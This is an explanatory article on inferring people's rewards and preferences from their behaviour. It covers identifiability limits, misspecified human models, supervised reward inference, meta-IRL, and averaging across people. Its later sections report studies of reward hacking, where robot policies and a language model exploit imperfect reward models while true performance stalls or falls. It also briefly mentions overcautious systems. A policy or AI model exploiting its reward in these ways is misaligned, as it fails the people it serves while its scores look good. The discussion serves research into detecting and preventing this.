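An assistant can't solve this problem by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the worker's favourite café is worth 1 and the other −1, so ordering from the wrong one loses 2. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, while any other rule loses more than 1 on average for one of the two possible favourites.

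A planner that ignores what the worker wants seems contrived, so the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The worker wants nothing, and the planner just contains the walk to B.
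- The worker gets a reward for every step they actually take, and greedily collects it.
- The worker hates every one of those steps, and always does what they hate most.

Each of these programs needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with the reward function reversed and a planner that minimises reward instead of maximising it. Preferring simpler explanations therefore isn't enough to determine even whether the worker likes or dislikes B.

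These results on simplicity hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and they assume a language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

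Evidence from inside an agent can sometimes help identify its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want him to win and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether the decision depends on the cards or on Bob's confidence, provided someone could tell what the variables stand for.

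### How wrong the assumed planner can be

In practice, observers assume a planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in this assumption are harmless, given a finite environment and unlimited data. They ask whether a reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

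If the observer assumes perfect planning, no error in that assumption is harmless. If the observer assumes the Boltzmann model instead, the inferred reward function still leads to the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the inferred reward function must also rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the only harmless error is a wrong value of $\beta$.

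An absent-minded worker who prefers B and occasionally wanders into A meets the condition for getting the optimal policies right. A worker who prefers A but believes it has closed does not, because their most frequent choice isn't the best one for them. Even with unlimited data, an observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that this worker prefers B.

The worker with the false belief plans as if A's door would not open, while the observer assumes they know it would, so the observer is wrong about the transitions behind the plan. Almost no models are robust to this kind of error, or to a wrong discount. Suppose A is one minute away and B five, and the worker discounts by 0.9 per minute. They walk to B only if it is worth at least $0.9^{-4}\approx1.52$ times as much as A. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.99 might infer a ratio of 1.2, which fits the walks to B under that assumption.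 But an assistant that plans with this ratio and the correct discount would choose A.

Skalse and Abate require exactly the same optimal policies, which is a strict condition. They expect a slightly wrong discount to give similar policies, but did not analyse such cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, instead measured how the error in the reward grows with the error in the human model.

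Their negative result applies to continuous actions. For any assumed planner and any dataset, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people differ in which end they prefer. People who strongly prefer the low end are also attracted to an interval at the high end that is so small it hardly affects their overall behaviour. But if the only action in the data falls inside that interval, the observer infers a preference for the high end.

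Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since someone has to place the oddity exactly where the data are. Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. The expected squared error is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

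where $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average is over the states the person visits. With $c=0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the bound.

They also recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed planner from near-perfect control towards a network that imitated the players.

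This is good evidence that better models of people lead to better reward estimates when the behaviour identifies the reward. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that it does, but this assumption fails in the café example. A worker who believes A has closed goes to B whichever café they prefer, so even an observer who knew about the belief could not identify the favourite from the walks.

The model's error is also large. Suppose the worker prefers A, and the observer's model predicts that someone with that preference goes to A 95% of the time, when the worker actually goes to B 95% of the time. The divergence is about 2.65 nats. The observer cannot detect this, because calculating the divergence requires the true reward function. If the observer wrongly assumes that the worker prefers B, the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

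### Tasks that need no reward estimate

For many purposes a forecast is enough. A delivery robot that has to keep out of the worker's way only needs to know that they will walk past A, and the cook at B can decide how much soup to make without knowing why people come. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction within inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred reward must match a person's real intentions if the aim is to understand their preferences, but not if the aim is to imitate them.

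Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so these predictions are safe too. If B lowered its prices, for example, all three versions of the office worker would still go there.

Other forecasts fail even for an agent without biases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, but not its internal model. In one example, a medical AI system has learned exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything observed so far. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these new patients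 and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition that the observer can check from the data. When it holds, the observer can rule out at least one action.

Some kinds of help don't require a reward estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's ability to bring about the outcomes they want, without a model of their reward function. These assistants were helpful in Overcooked and in a gridworld with obstacles. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) proposes advising people instead of deciding for them, and points out that an assistant must know a person's reward function before it can decide for them.

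In the café example, an assistant can mention that A is open. This helps a worker who thought it had closed and takes a few seconds of the others' time. It's a better first step than ordering lunch, which requires the assistant to choose a café.

### More environments and more people

Watching the same person under different conditions also works well if the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a known planner, behaviour in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. With no discounting, for instance, adding a bonus for arriving outside A and an equal penalty for moving on would not change the worker's walk. According to Rawat and Rust, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ enough.

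An unknown planner is a harder problem. The news about A and the office move separate the three explanations in the table, but a worker can have both a false belief and a habit. After hearing the news, this worker still goes to B out of habit. If the office moves instead, they still go to B because of the false belief. In either test alone, they look like someone who prefers B, and they would go to A only if both changes were made together.

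Both tests also assume that the worker plans the same way before and after the change. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies no matter how many environments the observer sees, because a planner can respond differently to each one.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that a person uses the same planner in similar environments. This assumption still allows the possibility that people dislike everything they choose, so Shah and colleagues also assume either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows the true rewards for some tasks.

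Shah and colleagues use the motivating example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The Boltzmann model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn such biases from data. This could give better reward estimates than a wrong assumption about the bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

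The worker may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is gradually learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. An observer might learn more about a newcomer's preferences from the weeks when the newcomer tries both cafés than from years of settled routine.

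A theory-of-mind network can learn from other people as well. Suppose A puts up a large "open" sign, and 30 of the 100 people who used to walk past it start going in. If the sign only informed them, about 30% of those who walked past preferred A but had not known it was open. A network trained on these people would learn to expect such switches, and 30% would be a well-founded prior probability that the same is true of a new office worker whom it has seen only on ordinary days. The network couldn't tell from the sign's effect which of the other 70 prefer B and which go there out of habit. It would also need training data on people whose routines had been interrupted.

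### What a known bias reveals

Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer knows the bias. A perfect planner who barely minds the extra walk goes to B whether they like it slightly more than A or much more. A short-sighted worker who values a lunch a few minutes away at half its true worth to them walks past A only if B is worth more than twice as much to them as A.

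*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found this effect in simulations. In one, a driver who wanted to get ahead had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. The observer started with 1.39 nats of uncertainty about which one. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced this by 0.70 nats, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead reduced it by only 0.004. The far-sighted driver merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four reward functions. The short-sighted driver sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared a lot about speed.

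In simulations of small random environments, all but one of the kinds of irrationality tested were, at some strength, more informative about the reward than perfect planning, given enough data. In some environments, a perfect planner's policy provably reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy identifies it completely, because the frequencies of the agent's choices show how strongly it prefers one option to another.

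These advantages depend on a correct model of the bias. When the observer treated systematically biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one.

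In the café example, an observer who wrongly believes that the worker is short-sighted would conclude that B is worth more than twice as much as A. If the worker actually prefers A and goes to B out of habit, this conclusion is further from the truth than the estimate of an observer who assumed perfect planning. Even if the assistant knew about the habit, it couldn't infer the favourite, because the worker would go to B whichever one they preferred. It would know only that the walks are not evidence of a preference.

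### Why ToMnet's embedding was readable

Rabinowitz and colleagues could identify each agent's favourite object from its character embedding in ToMnet, but those agents differed only in their preferences. They all saw the whole maze and used the same optimal planner, which the researchers knew, so the result is not a counterexample.

Suppose the experiment had also included agents with the opposite reward functions and a planner that minimises reward. These agents would take the same paths as the original ones and get the same embeddings. The region of the plot for agents with a high reward for the pink object would also contain agents with a low reward for it.

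## Learning rewards from behaviour labelled with known rewards

A researcher who knows every training agent's reward function can check whether any of the agents minimise their reward. If 1,000 agents walked to the pink object and all of them valued it, a network trained on their paths and rewards will infer that the next agent on such a path values it too. The path would also fit an agent that hates pink and seeks out what it hates, but no training agent behaved that way. Labels therefore replace an assumption about how agents plan with the assumption that the next agent comes from the same population as the labelled ones.

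Behaviour remains ambiguous when agents with different rewards act alike. Suppose a researcher knows that 80 of 100 office workers who walk past café A to café B prefer B. If a worker's favourite café again has a reward of 1 and the other 0.6, a network that minimises squared error will predict 0.92 for B and 0.68 for A. The lunch-ordering assistant had the same averages, but its prior was assumed, whereas the network learns its prior from the labels.

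### From trajectories to a reward at any state

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, turned this idea into a general method, SRI. Each training task comes with some trajectories that indicate what the person wants, and with a set of states labelled with their true reward. An encoder $f_\theta$ compresses the trajectories into a vector of 256 numbers, much like ToMnet's character embedding. A reward head $g_\theta$ takes this vector and any state $s$, and outputs the reward there. Training minimises

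$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g_\theta\big(s,\,f_\theta(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)\big)-R(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $R(s)$ is the true reward. The encoder runs once per task and the small reward head at every step, which keeps the estimate cheap enough to train a robot on. Because the head can be queried at any state, the designer doesn't need a formula for the reward.

The labelled states need not occur in the trajectories. If someone points at a shelf to show where a box should go, the trajectory contains no state in which a robot is holding the box, yet the robot will need reward estimates for such states. The designer therefore chooses the labelled states to cover the states a robot might reach, and the trajectories only have to identify the task.

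Doering and colleagues also trained a network on true desires, but their labels were how often an agent would choose each place. SRI outputs a reward function, so another system can plan with it.

### What more data can guarantee

With squared error, the best possible output is the posterior mean,

$$\bar R(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s)\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\big].$$

Schwarzer and colleagues extended Ramachandran and Amir's result on planning for this average to continuous environments. They also proved that, as the number of training tasks grows, SRI's rewards converge to $\bar R$ and the policies planned from them approach the highest expected return the behaviour allows. The proof needs these assumptions:

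- The environment is bounded, and the reward is bounded and continuous.
- The network can represent $\bar R$, and a small change in its input cannot cause an abrupt change in its output.
- Training finds the weights with the lowest loss.
- The labelled states cover every state a policy could reach.
- The new person's behaviour and reward come from the same joint distribution as the training examples.

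The last assumption, that the class of behaviour stays the same between training and use, matters most. The behaviour can be irrational to any degree, and nobody has to describe it. But suppose every training participant reached for the mirror image of their goal because their screen was flipped. The network learns to flip it back, so if the next person has a normal screen, it will send the robot to the wrong side. Even one person's behaviour can move outside the class over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume a policy that is fixed over time, which is false of anyone still learning.

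The guarantee is also relative to the evidence, so even with unlimited data the network would still give every office worker 0.92 and 0.68, values that none of them has.

### Biased agents in a gridworld

Shah and colleagues supplied a benchmark for rewards inferred from biased behaviour. Seven squares in a 14-by-14 maze carry a positive or negative reward, and a step sometimes slips sideways. One kind of agent plans perfectly. The others have these biases:

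- Naive agents set out for a large reward but give in to a smaller one on the way.
- Sophisticated agents foresee the temptation and take a longer, riskier route around it.
- Myopic agents plan only a few steps ahead.
- Overconfident agents underestimate the chance of slipping, and underconfident ones overestimate it.

Each of the six kinds also has a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the true return from planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the return from planning with the true reward.

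Schwarzer and colleagues trained SRI on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards. It scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of agent and at least matched the best earlier method for each.

Two features of the test make it easier than it sounds. The network received the agent's complete policy, with the probability of every action in every square, so it did not have to infer anything from a few observations. Also, as Shah and colleagues note, an assistant that knows only where the best square is can go there and stay, which is close to optimal. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network inferred the rewards of the other six squares correctly.

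### Learning from gestures and mirror images

The harder tests used Meta-World, a simulator of a robot arm. In the *reach* task the gripper has to move to a hidden goal position, and in *pick-place* it has to pick up an object and carry it to the goal. The network inferred a reward from the demonstrations alone, and a robot then learned the task by reinforcement learning on that reward. The score is 1 at the goal, 0 at the starting distance and negative further away, averaged over the episode. Because the robot needs time to get to the goal, even training on the true reward gives only 0.96 for reach and 0.90 for pick-place.

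In one set of deliberately unhelpful demonstrations, the arm reached towards the goal of a pick-place task but never touched the object. SRI scored 0.82 using rewards it inferred from these gestures alone. Three imitation methods scored zero or slightly below, as expected, since they copy the demonstrations and get no labels.

In another set, the arm reached for a point displaced from the goal by a fixed rule:

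$$t=o+\alpha\,(g-o),$$

where $g$ is the goal's horizontal position, $o$ is the centre of the workspace and $t$ is where the arm goes. At $\alpha=-1$ it reaches for the mirror image. SRI handled this almost perfectly, because each target corresponds to exactly one goal. At $\alpha=0$ every arm reaches for the centre whatever its goal, and no method could recover the horizontal position. Random noise was harder for SRI than a consistent error, for the same reason: what counts is how much information about the goal survives in the behaviour, however bad the behaviour is.

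The table gives scores for demonstrations in which the arm draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal. It also includes two variants of the method. One predicts the goal's coordinates, which Meta-World's built-in controller then uses as its target, and the other predicts the best action in each state.

| Network's output | Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
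| Reward | 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Reward | 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reward | 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Reward | 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Goal | 80 | one goal per task | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Action | 80 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The results in the first row required 12.8 million labelled states, which a simulator can generate with almost no effort. With 8,000 labels, reward inference failed completely at pick-place, while the other two variants still worked well. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to how inference errors affect the policy. A goal that is one centimetre off leads to a policy that is one centimetre off, but a small error in a reward can change which policy is best.

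The goal variant also benefited from a controller that could already grasp and carry. This variant requires someone to know in advance that a position is enough to describe the task. The action variant needs labels from someone who knows the best action for the robot's own joints, and its policy becomes wrong if the environment's dynamics change. A reward remains usable after such a change because the robot can retrain on it.

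### One demonstration and no labels

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) had shown this advantage of rewards without using any labels. Its method, PEMIRL, learns from demonstrations of related tasks, with no record of which task each one shows. An inference network compresses one demonstration into a context vector $m$, and a reward network outputs $f(s,a,m)$. A policy is trained to maximise this reward, while a discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The objective also includes a term that favours behaviour from which $m$ can be recovered. Without this term, the reward network could learn a single reward for all tasks, regardless of $m$.

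The researchers showed the system one demonstration of a new task, then changed the environment. In a maze, they moved a barrier from one side to the other, and in a walking task they disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant".

| What controls the agent | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from an imitation method | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's own policy, unchanged | −28.9 | −46.8 |
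| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The policies kept steering towards the side where the gap used to be. The inferred reward pointed to the goal itself, so a new policy could find another way. An ordinary inverse method with no context vector learned what Yu and colleagues call an "average" reward across tasks, and a policy trained on it scored −29.1 in the maze. (The ant had only two tasks, forwards and backwards, so one demonstration had to settle only which of the two it was.)

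PEMIRL needs no labels because it assumes that the demonstrators are good at what they do. In its model, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, apart from the effect of the environment's dynamics. If demonstrators always reached for the mirror image of their goal, PEMIRL would infer that the mirror image was the goal. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) describes two main approaches to inferring rewards from few demonstrations: using context vectors of this kind, and learning a good initial reward function that one gradient step can adapt. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the setup to large populations of interacting agents.

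*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes an approach between trusting demonstrators and labelling their rewards. It requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and keeps every reward function consistent with those limits. Someone still has to know the limits, and the method produces a set of reward functions rather than one.

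### When the average suits nobody

SRI gives a system something it can plan with. Whether it should depends partly on what the average hides.

Suppose a robot has to bring a tool to one of two benches six metres apart, and the worker's behaviour leaves both equally likely. If the reward labels are minus the squared distance from the right bench, the average reward is −18 at either bench and −9 halfway between them, so the robot puts the tool in the middle, three metres from either bench. If the labels are instead 1 at the right bench and 0 everywhere else, the average is 0.5 at each bench and 0 in the middle, so the robot picks a bench. The theorem holds in both cases. The shape of the labels determines whether a compromise is rewarded, and a designer who chose squared distance because it is easy to learn may not have intended to reward one.

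An average can also conceal a small chance of serious harm. Among people who behave like a certain worker, say 90% enjoy a dish with nuts, which is worth 1 to them, and 10% are allergic, which makes it worth −5. The average is 0.4. A plain dish is worth 0.3 to everyone, so a system that plans with averages orders the dish with nuts. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposes a different objective, which gives weight $\lambda$ to the expected return and $1-\lambda$ to the average over the worst cases. If the worst cases are the worst 10%, this objective favours the plain dish for any $\lambda$ below 0.98. Too much weight on the worst cases makes a system overcautious, and the paper's example is a car that never merges.

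SRI cannot currently use this objective, because its output for the dish with nuts is 0.4 whether one person in ten is allergic or everybody mildly likes it. A method that infers a distribution over rewards, such as QVIRL, would distinguish the two cases.

Averaging across people also raises a problem of scale. If Ana values café A at 1 and B at 0, and Ben values A at 0 and B at 0.8, the sum favours A. Doubling Ben's numbers makes the sum favour B, although his behaviour is unchanged. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore applies voting rules to policies, since these rules need only each person's ranking of the policies. A simulator labels everyone's rewards on one scale, but people who rate outcomes themselves will use different scales, and a network that averages over people who behave alike will mix them.

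Labels that come from comparisons ("which of these do you prefer?") don't require numerical rewards, but they still get averaged. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one reward to such comparisons in the standard way ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. Suppose 51% of people rank three cafés A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. Café A beats each rival 51% of the time. Café B beats A 49% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 74.5%, so B comes first although a majority prefers A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the winner as the option that no subgroup strongly objects to. That is a reasonable way to choose a café for a shared lunch, but the wrong one for an assistant serving one person, since most people here would prefer A.

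### Why pick-place needed an accurate reward

A policy trained on an estimated reward learns to reach states where the estimate is high, including states where it is high by mistake. The average error over labelled states is a poor measure of this problem. If a network is exactly right in 9,999 states out of 10,000 and overestimates the reward in the last one by 3, its mean squared error is only 0.0009, but the policy may learn to reach that state and stay there.

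The proof of SRI's convergence avoids this problem by requiring the estimate to be accurate in every state. If the error is at most $\delta$ in each state, the resulting policy loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in return. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the maximum loss is 0.2.

Pick-place shows how hard this is to achieve with finite data. Its reward has small *shaping* terms, which guide the gripper towards the object and into a grasp, and a large bonus that appears abruptly on success. This jump also conflicts with the theorem's assumption of a continuous reward. Squared error gives most weight to the largest mistakes, so the network used its capacity to fit the bonus and got the shaping terms slightly wrong. Suppose hovering beside the object is truly worth 0.30 and holding it 0.35, but the network estimates 0.36 and 0.34. The errors are small, but they reverse the ranking, so a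 policy that improves by small steps gets more reward for letting go. It may never carry the object far enough to receive the bonus. Many of the trained policies never grasped the object.

Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the problem by raising the share of pick-place states in the training data from 5% to 20% as training went on. They couldn't use the common remedy of keeping the policy close to the demonstrations, because the demonstrations may be very poor. They suggest keeping it close to the labelled states instead, or labelling the states that the policy visits and training again.

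*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses the same trap for policies that learn by gradient steps. Even if a bad output doesn't have the highest estimated reward, the policy can stall near it when its estimate lies between the policy's current average and the estimate for the best output. Other errors do no harm. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) derives a bound on the lost return that depends on both the error in the reward, which is all that least squares considers, and the difference between the states visited by the optimal policies for the estimated and true rewards. The bound is zero if the estimate leads the robot to the same states as the true reward, however large the error in the reward is.

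### Success and failure rising together

Testing the policy doesn't always reveal the problem either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies using rewards from Robometer, a network that scores camera images of a robot against an instruction. A policy can exploit an inferred reward in the same way as it can exploit Robometer's scores, although Robometer doesn't infer anything from a person's behaviour.

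When the robot was instructed to open the middle drawer, training on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 24% after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training on true success.

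Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from its starting point. The new probability of each trajectory is

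$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of everything the policy did before. On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If every outcome of a given kind got its average score, then with $\beta=0.5$ successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, both replacing attempts that ended in neither. Wrong drawers would become more common even though the reward model scored successes higher on average.

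This gives designers a check they can make before training, by running the initial policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes, and seeing whether any kind of failure scores above the outcomes it competes with. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it, and they had made seven of them before training. They also found a fix, which was to put every object not named in the instruction back in its place after each attempt in the simulator, then render the images again and score those. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong drawers by only 1.9.

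Both remedies depend on knowing what kind of failure to look for. A wrong drawer is easy to define as a failure, but the failures that matter in an estimate of what a person values may be ones nobody has thought to label.

Optimising an imperfect reward can improve true performance at first and then reduce it, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found in a wide range of environments. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learned from scores based on lists of criteria. Its true score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this happens in general. Optimisation changes which outputs the model produces, so a reward that is accurate on the old outputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones.

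Whether the drawer robot got worse depends on how we value opening the wrong drawer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts behaviour as reward hacking only when the true reward falls below what a base policy earned. If opening the wrong drawer is useless but harmless, the robot improved. If it does as much harm as opening the right drawer does good, the robot got slightly worse, since the 10.9 for the wrong drawer exceeds the 10.2 for the right one. We can't settle this with the success rate or Robometer.

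### Where labels for human values could come from

All of SRI's labels came from simulators whose rewards the researchers had written or generated. Schwarzer and colleagues name ratings, preferences and facial expressions as possible substitutes, but leave their use as an open problem. These substitutes differ in who supplies the label and when.

Researchers can tell participants what to achieve and use that as the label. This is the easiest way to get behaviour and rewards together, and a network would learn many real human mistakes from it. But the label records only the assignment. Someone asked to carry a cup to the table will also try not to spill it, and if the label is 1 whenever the cup is on the table, the network learns that spilling doesn't lower the reward. The participant may also mainly want to finish and go home. The mistakes may not carry over to other tasks either, since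 Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases on different tasks because they may use rules of thumb specific to each. A network trained on assigned kitchen tasks would then encounter biases in driving that it wasn't trained on.

**Stated goals.** People can say what they want, and the goal variant of SRI shows how far a few statements might go, since 80 labelled goals were enough for a score of 0.93 on reach. What people say covers the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. They treat her reward function as evidence about what she wants, with the likelihood

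$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ contains the weights she wrote down for each kind of terrain, $w^*$ contains her true weights, and $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$. That environment has no lava, so the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and her true weight for lava has no effect. The robot stays as uncertain about lava as before, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

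SRI, by contrast, needs labels that cover every state a policy could reach, so a designer might apply Alice's formula to lava too. The network would then learn the resulting number as if she had meant it.

**Later endorsement.** An assistant can act and then ask whether the person is glad it did. This picks up side effects that no assignment or statement mentioned, and it labels the states that the trained policy visits, which are the states Schwarzer and colleagues want labelled. But it is slow, and some harm is done before anyone can object. The policy can also shape the person's judgement. The worker whom the robot steered to the near bench may have got used to it by the time someone asks. People also judge by what they know, so an office worker can be happy with the lunch that an assistant ordered from B without knowing that A is open.
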